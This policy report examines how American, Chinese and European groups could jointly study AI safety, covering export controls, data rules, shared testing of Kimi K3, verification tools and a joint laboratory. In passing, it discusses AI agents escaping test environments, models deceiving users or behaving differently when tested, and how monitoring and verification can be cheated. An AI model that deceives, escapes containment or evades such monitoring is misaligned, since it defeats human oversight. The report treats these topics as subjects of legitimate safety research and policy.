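The Paris group could run the experiments on Claude and send its answers to Shanghai, but American companies' terms usually forbid using outputs to develop competing models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, the most likely Chinese partner, builds its own InternLM models, so it would need to agree to use the answers only for analysis. That agreement would be hard to enforce because the Paris group could not easily tell whether the answers had been used to train the next InternLM model.

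In September 2026 three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the outputs of American models, The Straits Times reported. It was the American government's most serious accusation yet. The firms included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and the agencies thought the Chinese government had probably known about the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless".

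Earlier in the year, Anthropic had said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If those figures are accurate, they would be hard to explain as ordinary use. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders cannot inspect the account records. Answers from a Chinese model that resemble Claude's would be weaker evidence, because the internet contains a lot of text generated by American models.

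The dispute also makes legitimate research harder. A study of deception may require sending thousands of slightly different prompts automatically and recording every answer. A system that looks for distillation could easily flag this as suspicious. The groups would be wise to tell the company about the study beforehand, but that would give the company a chance to refuse.

### Computing

Studying Kimi K3 takes much less computing power than training it. The model has more than two trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take up at least two terabytes of memory, which would require at least 25 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The groups would want more chips to handle long conversations.

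The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to limit the country's military and AI capabilities. Since January 2026, BIS has considered licences for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal. Exporters must meet conditions on testing, supply and customer checks, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The Shanghai laboratory could not avoid the licence requirement by opening an office in Paris. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that the requirement applies to organisations headquartered in China wherever they are located.

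Until November, a Chinese company could often rent the same chips in a third country. On 16 November BIS issued a rule meant to prevent this. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm that supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. The firm is also suspected of diverting advanced chips to China.

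A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if it knows the centre will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes to TechCrunch.

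A project using 50 chips would be far below the threshold, but a company training a frontier model could make little progress while staying under it. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore mostly affects the training of large models, though a company might try to stay below the threshold by dividing its work among unconnected data centres.

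The rule also covers work done for a Chinese company. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule takes into account both the direct customer and anyone for whom that customer trains or provides models. If the Paris group trained a large model for a Chinese company on a European cluster, the supplier would need to count that use. A data centre that already provides access above the threshold has 90 days to obtain a licence.

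Paperwork may still leave small projects without a data centre willing to host them, even where the law allows the work. A supplier has to keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers, and if the centre cannot explain its checks, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it. The centre's operator may decide that a Shanghai laboratory wanting 50 chips is not worth the trouble.

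The rule is too new to have measurable effects, though *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) predicts that it will hurt Chinese companies that train models in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. Earlier controls have probably had some effect. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by October, a fifth of the 10²⁶ in the abandoned American rule. More efficient designs or smaller budgets could explain some of the difference.

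Congress may tighten the rules again. The House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access in general, but the Senate has not passed it.

### China's proposed export controls

The Shanghai laboratory also has to consider what it may send abroad. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Six of the AI technologies would be banned from export and the other 17 would need a licence, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, summarises the main categories:

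| Proposed ban | Proposed licence |
|---|---|
| Systems highly successful at running malicious code, escaping test environments or copying themselves | Core technology of frontier models, including weights and source code |
| Models trained on "core data", whose leak could seriously threaten the state, the economy or society | Most models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category |
| Frontier agents for critical infrastructure, central government or the military | Other frontier agents |
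| Highly accurate detection of fakes in data that crosses the border | Tools that find and exploit software flaws |

A model would count as frontier if it used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on a recognised measure such as performance or usage. ChinaTalk found that no Chinese model had passed the training threshold by 20 October, but four had passed the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3. The ranking test could cover many more, because the draft doesn't specify which rankings count.

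The bans and licences are only proposals, but a registration requirement took effect immediately. Anyone exporting a listed technology must register first, even if the transfer had already begun. Exporting includes selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad or passing control of it to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form also has a question about exports made without a contract. A researcher who informally sends unpublished code to a colleague in Paris has to judge whether the requirement applies.

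The draft does not cover published research or already public models, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The Shanghai laboratory could therefore keep studying the published Kimi K3 with its partners. The ministries have also promised "automatic licences" for new open-source releases and for research with foreign partners. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn exporters not to treat these concessions as exemptions until the final rules appear.

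There is no procedure yet for automatic licences on technology. The commerce ministry has suggested that exporters could report a transfer and proceed immediately, but Colville notes that automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. That delay would be minor for a year-long study but would matter more to partners exchanging new versions of a model every week.

The bans could cause more trouble. If the Shanghai team built an agent that was very good at escaping test environments, to test ways of catching it, the draft might prevent the team from sending the agent to Paris. The Shanghai team could still publish a description of the experiment, but the French team would have to build its own agent to check the result.

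China's commerce ministry says the controls are meant to keep AI safe and under human control, and to stop attackers from using it against infrastructure or government systems. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that one of the covered items, methods for combining different makers' chips, carries no risk of misuse but does help China work around American controls. The article describes the draft as a way for Beijing to gain the power to veto transfers, while promising not to use that power for now.

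Colville similarly thinks that the priority is monitoring and that open releases will continue, but that the ministries could later use the licences to delay or block releases. A government can both worry about misuse and want bargaining power.

Early evidence suggests that the draft has not stopped open releases. DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system for running models more efficiently, four days after the announcement, although Colville thinks the new controls might cover it. According to ChinaTalk, the draft may encourage companies to rush to publish large models before the final rules take effect, since models that are already public are exempt. That would leave them less time for safety testing.

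### Data and software flaws

The three groups would want to share transcripts of their conversations with the model. Chinese rules from March 2024 let data from academic cooperation leave the country without a security assessment if it contains no personal information or "important data". The regulator defines important data as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety, but organisations need not declare data as important unless the authorities have notified them or published a list that includes it. Transcripts of invented conversations about fictional people should easily meet these conditions.

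Real users' conversations would be harder to share in any direction. EU privacy law requires legal safeguards before personal data goes to China, and in 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, partly for failing to meet that requirement. American rules from the same year restrict transfers of large amounts of sensitive personal data to China, to keep it from foreign intelligence services. If the groups used only invented conversations, they would avoid most of these problems but learn less about how models deceive ordinary people.

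A study of deception may also turn up software flaws, especially if the model is an agent that can write and run code. Under Chinese rules in force since September 2021, the maker of a product must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has fixed it, and they may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker. If the Shanghai team found a flaw in an American company's software, it could therefore tell that company but not its own partners in California.

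The stated purpose of the rules is to get flaws repaired before attackers find them. Foreign experts worry that the ministry passes the information to Chinese intelligence agencies, which could exploit the flaws before they are repaired. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to a rise in Chinese attacks through previously unknown flaws, but the timing of the rise is weak evidence that the rules caused it.

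The rules have affected how Chinese companies behave. In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, which is widely used software, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry then suspended a partnership with the business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw. A Chinese laboratory would consider that case before sharing anything that looked like a flaw.

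If an AI agent escaped from the Shanghai laboratory's computers and damaged someone else's, the laboratory would have to report it to the authorities. Colville notes that Chinese rules don't require it to tell the public, and that American federal law has no general duty of public disclosure either. The partners' agreement would need to require each to warn the others, though the Shanghai laboratory could promise to do so only as far as Chinese law allowed.

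### Publishing with a listed institution

The project would face more obstacles if the Chinese partner were the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In March 2025 the United States added the academy to its Entity List, which bars exporters from sending American goods, software or technology to listed organisations without a licence. According to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*, American officials judged that the academy was developing large AI models and advanced chips for military purposes. The academy called the decision baseless and said it was a private non-profit institution.

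The list restricts what Americans may send to an organisation but places no similar limit on what they may receive from it. It does not ban conversation or joint authorship. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, yet Americans can freely download its published models. The Californian group could write a paper with the academy about Kimi K3 if both sides used only published material, but it might need a licence to send the academy unpublished software.

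Many institutions avoid partners on the US export-control list altogether, because a mistake could lead to a fine and a university's lawyers have little to gain from approving a paper. In 2019 the IEEE, an American engineering society, stopped employees of the Chinese company Huawei from reviewing papers after the government added the company to the list. Chinese scientists protested, and the society lifted the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

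The AI conference NeurIPS had a similar dispute in March 2026. Its submission rules pointed authors to an American sanctions database and seemed to exclude papers from a wide range of listed Chinese institutions. Chinese scientific bodies called for a boycott. The organisers apologised and limited the exclusion to a much shorter list, saying the first version went beyond what the law required. In both cases, organisers thought the restrictions were broader than they were, and Chinese researchers could have lost access to work that was legal to share.

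### Travel

The groups could do most of the work remotely, but they might want to spend a week together examining the model. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal secrets about Chinese technology, or that the United States might detain them and use them as a bargaining chip. Press reports the following month said that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. The travel advice isn't a published law, so it is difficult to know how many people it affects. Junior researchers might still be allowed to attend conferences that famous ones would be told to miss.

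Americans can face limits too. Since November 2024, Texas has barred its employees from travelling to China for work, to protect them and the state's institutions from Chinese influence. A researcher at a public university in Austin could therefore legally co-author the paper on deception in Kimi K3 but not visit Shanghai on university business to discuss it. The Californian group faces no such state ban, but it would probably be simplest for everyone to meet in Paris, if the Chinese researchers could get permission to travel.

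## Arrangements for combining the work

The options range from collaboration between researchers without any agreement between governments to a treaty and a shared laboratory. Intermediate options include agreements to accept one another's test results, research hosted in a third country, and jointly built verification tools. The more demanding arrangements could produce knowledge that the simpler ones cannot, but they also give each party more ways to block the work.

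### Separate work, shared tests

In the least demanding arrangement, each region does its own research and publishes it in a form the others can rerun. Much of this already happens. American researchers contribute methods and benchmarks, Chinese developers contribute open weights and tests for agents, and Britain contributes Inspect and grants. But *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), notes that laboratories' protocols for deeper safety tests are rarely compatible. It suggests mapping the terms in existing standards into one open glossary.

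A laboratory could go further by publishing its prompts, code, settings and raw results along with each score, holding back only dangerous material such as working jailbreaks. Somebody would also have to maintain the software, because a test that ran on last year's models may not run on this year's. The main cost would be the salaries of a few engineers.

A public test becomes less useful over time because its questions end up in the training data of later models. Keeping some questions secret helps to detect this. If a model answers 85% of the public questions correctly but only 65% of equally difficult secret ones, its developer has probably trained it on the public set. Each region could keep its own set of secret questions, as in the biological tests described earlier.

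Nobody has a duty to keep publishing, and the American government centre has already stopped. A withdrawal does limited damage, because the other regions keep everything they have downloaded.

### Accepting one another's results

Under mutual recognition, an institute accepts a foreign test result instead of running the test itself. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for exploring how this might work internationally at the first meeting of TC260's AI safety working group on 31 March 2026, AI Safety in China reported. The group has 89 member organisations, including several foreign-invested companies, according to *Overview of TC260 First Standards Week 2026* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. One of the group's vice-chairs comes from a research institute of China's police ministry, which could make Western governments wary.

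At the United Nations, Costa Rica proposed that countries agree on terms, risk categories and documentation before the 2027 dialogue on AI governance, and meanwhile prepare to recognise one another's tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Looking ahead Synergies between the EU AI Office UK AISI* (2025) suggests that the two bodies should align how they measure risk so that each can recognise the other's measurements.

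Before an institute in London could rely on a result from Shanghai, the two would have to agree on:

- Which system they mean. A digital fingerprint can confirm that both have the same weights, but the tools and safeguards around the model must match too. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) asks evaluators to separate what a model can do from the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.
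- What counts as harm. As the word *anquan* shows, "safe" could otherwise refer to hacking or to political content.
- How to run the test. In the institutes' first joint pilot, according to NIST, the teams recorded how much randomness they allowed in the model's answers and how long those answers could be. Tests of agents also need a fixed computing budget and number of attempts.
- Who scores the answers, and how often the scorers make mistakes.
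- How each laboratory proves its competence and independence.
- When a result expires. ITU points out that models now change weekly, so an annual certificate may describe a system that no longer exists.
- What each government may do with the result.

A government can recognise another government's test results without accepting its decisions. Britain, for example, could accept a Chinese finding that a model attempts 15% of harmful tasks and still set its own limit at 5%.

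Laboratories that test ordinary products often demonstrate their competence by examining identical samples and comparing results. AI institutes could do the same with an open model in which the organisers had hidden a known flaw, to see which institutes found it. Even then, governments may accept only some of one another's test results. About 30 countries recognise one another's security certificates for computer products under the Common Criteria arrangement, but since 2014 it has mostly covered the less demanding levels of testing. China is not a member.

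The World Internet Conference report, whose leaders work in Beijing and Cambridge, recommends starting by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, and exploring recognition later. It assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for recognising certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders. The assessment relied on public documents and covered more than model testing, but it suggests that most governments would have to build much of these arrangements from scratch.

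### A trial with Kimi K3

An open-weight model is a sensible first case. *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (The Wire China, 2026) argues that such models spread easily across borders, so their risks are more global than those of closed models. For example, American, Chinese and European institutes might want to know how often Kimi K3 attempts a harmful computing task when a user asks in Chinese.

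The American team supplies the method, which is to place the model in a sealed, simulated company network, give it tools and a request, and record whether it refuses or starts the harmful action. The Chinese team writes 400 harmful requests about fictional companies, plus 100 harmless ones to catch a model that refuses everything. CAICT would be well suited to write these requests, because its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, released in February 2026, added deception, loss of control, dangerous misuse and agents. AI Safety in China reports that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of these areas.

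All three teams agree on what each request means and what counts as an attempt. The Chinese team then runs the test, and AISI or the EU's AI Office repeats it without seeing the score. If the Chinese team finds attempts in a share *p₁* of the *n* harmful cases and the European team finds *p₂*, a rough limit on the gap that chance could explain is:

2 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With 400 cases and results of 12% and 15%, the limit is 4.8 percentage points, so chance could explain the three-point gap. If the European figure were 22%, the gap would be ten points against a limit of 5.3, and the teams would need another explanation. The formula treats the two sets of cases as independent, but both teams use the same requests, so comparing the answers case by case would detect smaller differences.

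The institutes should write their rule for disagreements before anyone sees a score, because each may otherwise prefer the explanation that suits it. It could work like this:

1. The teams compare fingerprints, settings and computing budgets, and rerun the test if anything differs.
2. Reviewers from each institute label 50 disputed transcripts without seeing the original labels or knowing which laboratory produced them. If the new labels remove the gap, scoring was the cause.
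3. A laboratory outside the three regions, perhaps in Singapore, repeats the test with both set-ups.
4. If the gap remains, the institutes publish both results, and no government treats the model as having passed.

Tests of dangerous ability need a different final step, in which the higher score should count unless the model cheated or the scorer made a mistake. A model that breaks into a system in a valid run has shown that it can, even if another laboratory could not get it to do so.

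| Step | Status | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Run an American test on a Chinese model | Done | CAISI and AISI ran ExploitBench on Kimi K3; Z.ai ran it on GLM-5.3 |
| Add Chinese-language cases | Partly done | The institutes' network tested Mandarin prompts, but without a Chinese institute |
| Repeat the test in Europe | Partly done | AISI evaluated Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI, not as a separate repeat |
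| Use an American method with cases from a Chinese institute | Apparently untried | |
| Have Chinese and foreign reviewers label the same answers blind | Apparently untried | |
| Apply a rule for disagreement agreed in advance | Apparently untried | |
| Rely on the shared result instead of testing again | Apparently untried | |

Two days of computing on 32 H100s would cost each team only about $4,600, at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. Staff would cost far more, because people would have to write the cases and read the transcripts. An institute with few staff could bring in outsiders, as Australia did when it drew on five research groups for the multilingual tests (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*).

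The trial could still fail when its results are used, for instance if a bad result led to an American ban. A result that CAICT accepted might also have little influence elsewhere in the Chinese government. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that China has no specialised central body for AI safety and divides oversight among several agencies.

### Research in a third country

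Some research is easier when people work in the same room, such as working out why two reviewers disagree about an answer. A laboratory in a country such as Singapore could bring together researchers who cannot easily visit one another. Each region would send staff and pay part of the cost, while the host would provide visas, computing power and one set of employment rules. The researchers would study open-weight models and publish everything.

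Singapore has already hosted a conference on research priorities and run several of the institutes' joint tests. A permanent laboratory would be a bigger commitment, costing about $9 million a year for 30 researchers at an assumed $250,000 each and 64 rented H100s. That is close to the budget AP reports for the American federal centre.

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna, is a good precedent for a joint safety laboratory. Scientific organisations from 12 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, founded it in 1972, during the Cold War. Its staff studied civilian problems such as energy and air pollution, and its models later helped European governments negotiate limits on the pollution that causes acid rain. When the Reagan administration withdrew American government funding in 1982, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over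 the membership with private money. A safety laboratory would likewise be more likely to survive if universities and academies belonged to it and no single government could close it by leaving.

Moving the laboratory to Singapore would leave some legal problems unsolved, because American export rules and Chinese limits on travel would still apply. Singapore would face pressure from both countries, particularly if either suspected the other of using the laboratory to get chips or recruit staff.

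### Verification tools built by rivals

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would need a way to check compliance. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples of claims a data centre operator could make that a tool might check, such as that the centre does not train models but only runs them, that it runs the exact model that passed a test, or that training follows agreed code and data. Amodo builds such tools, so it has an interest in presenting them as feasible.

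Its pilot system uses network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable, on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. In a system of this kind, a checker reruns a random sample of the recorded work on a trusted machine and compares the results. If a share *f* of the work differs from what the operator declared, and the checker reruns *n* pieces, the chance of finding at least one false piece is:

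1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the work is false, rerunning 300 pieces gives a 95% chance of catching at least one false piece. The calculation assumes that the comparison is accurate and that the taps record everything. Rerunning the work would not reveal a second, undeclared data centre.

*Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, describes another design, in which a small second computer attached to an AI chip monitors the chip. The monitor would have to be secure, but could be easier to make than the AI chip. MIRI also warns that indirect monitoring is hard to protect against cheating, partly because developers may learn to train models with less computing power or spread training across many sites.

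A joint project would give rivals another reason to trust the tool. American engineers know the most widely used AI chips, Chinese engineers could make the tool work on Chinese chips, and European specialists in formal verification could prove that its core software meets its specification. The three groups would choose one claim, publish a design and build separate copies from their own suppliers. Each would then try to cheat the others' copies. Bucknall and colleagues cite international encryption standards as a precedent, since countries share a standard but keep their own implementations secure.

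Publishing a design isn't enough by itself. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that a random-number generator in an American encryption standard could contain a backdoor, but NIST did not drop it until 2014. A better model is the contest NIST ran to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard. Cryptographers from several countries attacked one another's designs in public, and a Belgian entry won in 2000. Part of this approach already exists for AI. According to Amodo, the startup Lucid Computing lets a government-funded team attack its verification tools and publish its findings, including the failures.

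David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thinks checking China's compliance would be impossible. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that, even under pessimistic assumptions, governments could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Sacks may be right about today's tools, but that is a reason to develop better ones before an agreement depends on them.

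*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) proposes that scientists from China, the United States, Europe and Singapore design safety checks together. Dong, a researcher at Tsinghua, accepts that a model may behave differently during a test, so a single inspection would not be enough. Prototypes need only a few racks of chips, but fitting the tools to every large data centre would require major investment. Even if the tools work, they could go unused if the governments never agree on a rule to verify.

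### A joint laboratory

The most ambitious proposals take CERN as their model. This particle physics laboratory near Geneva has pooled its members' money and scientists since 1954. The proposals share the comparison but would create very different organisations:

- In 2023 Ian Hogarth, now chair of AISI, suggested an "Island", a highly secure facility where researchers would do the most dangerous work on AGI, with such work banned elsewhere.
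- The same year, Lewis Ho and colleagues proposed an international AI Safety Project that would give safety researchers large amounts of computing power and access to advanced models.
- In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does. Its purpose was mainly to strengthen European research.
- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies, which would leave China out.

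Ho's version is the most relevant to AGI safety. The United States would contribute models and chips, China would contribute researchers and its own models, and Europe would contribute a site and experience of running shared laboratories. All three would contribute money. They would first need a treaty, a funding formula and an agreement with the companies that own the models. The laboratory could then run experiments that no university can afford, such as training the same large model in several ways to see which version deceives its users. Renting 10,000 H100 chips at $3 per chip per hour would cost about $260 million a year, excluding salaries.

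CERN's convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results. An AI laboratory could not safely publish everything, because its findings might include ways to attack real systems and because a model's weights are much easier to copy than a particle accelerator. Ho and colleagues recognised that companies might refuse the project access for security reasons, and warned that it could draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most advanced systems.

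ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is a closer political match because its members include the United States, China, Russia and the EU. They signed the agreement in 2006 and supply most of the parts so that their industries gain experience. This makes the machine harder to assemble, and faults in parts of the reactor vessel and its cooling pipes required long repairs. In 2024 ITER's managers postponed the start of research from 2025 to 2034. Bucknall and colleagues note that private fusion companies may overtake ITER.

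Some of ITER's nine-year delay comes from the difficulty of building a fusion reactor. An AI laboratory would avoid that difficulty by buying standard chips, but it would still need several governments to agree on budgets, staff and access. Nine years is about 15 times the six or seven months by which Chinese models trail American ones, so if the laboratory ran as late as ITER, its research questions would be long outdated by the time it began work.

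ITER kept Russia as a member after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, whereas CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024. Shared ownership of expensive equipment may help keep partners together, but it also makes a failing project hard to close. A small shared computing cluster would be a less risky start, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest it could also be used to try out verification tools.

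### Comparing the five

The ratings below are judgements, and those for mutual recognition assume that the institutes test open-weight models.

| Arrangement | Research gain | Exposure of secrets | Legal obstacles | Dependence on good relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate work, shared tests | Moderate, and available now | Low | Low | Low |
| Mutual recognition | Moderate, mainly better and less duplicated testing | Low | Low to moderate | Moderate |
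| Research in a third country | Moderate to high | Moderate | Moderate to high | High |
| Joint verification tools | Low for alignment, high for checking agreements | Low to moderate | Moderate | Moderate to build, high to use |
| Joint laboratory | Potentially the highest, but slow and uncertain | High | High | Very high |

A sceptic could conclude from the table that rivals can easily share only the least useful work. A glossary will not solve the problem of aligning a system more capable than people, and researchers may learn little from tests of Kimi K3 about a stronger model that a company keeps in-house.

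A finding can be useful to everyone without revealing anyone's secrets, especially if it concerns whether a test works. The multilingual tests, for example, showed that people and an AI judge can often disagree. The institutes learned this from two public models that are now old, but a company can use it to improve how it grades its newest unreleased model. Similarly, the alignment methods that Chen and colleagues' agents developed on small open models worked on larger ones.

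Companies and close allies would have to do most of the work on dangers that appear only in the most capable models, and on tests that contain knowledge about weapons. Rivals might still be able to check that this work had been done. One aim of the verification research that MIRI describes is to certify a model's evaluations, so that a company could prove it had run an agreed test on a particular model without handing over the weights.
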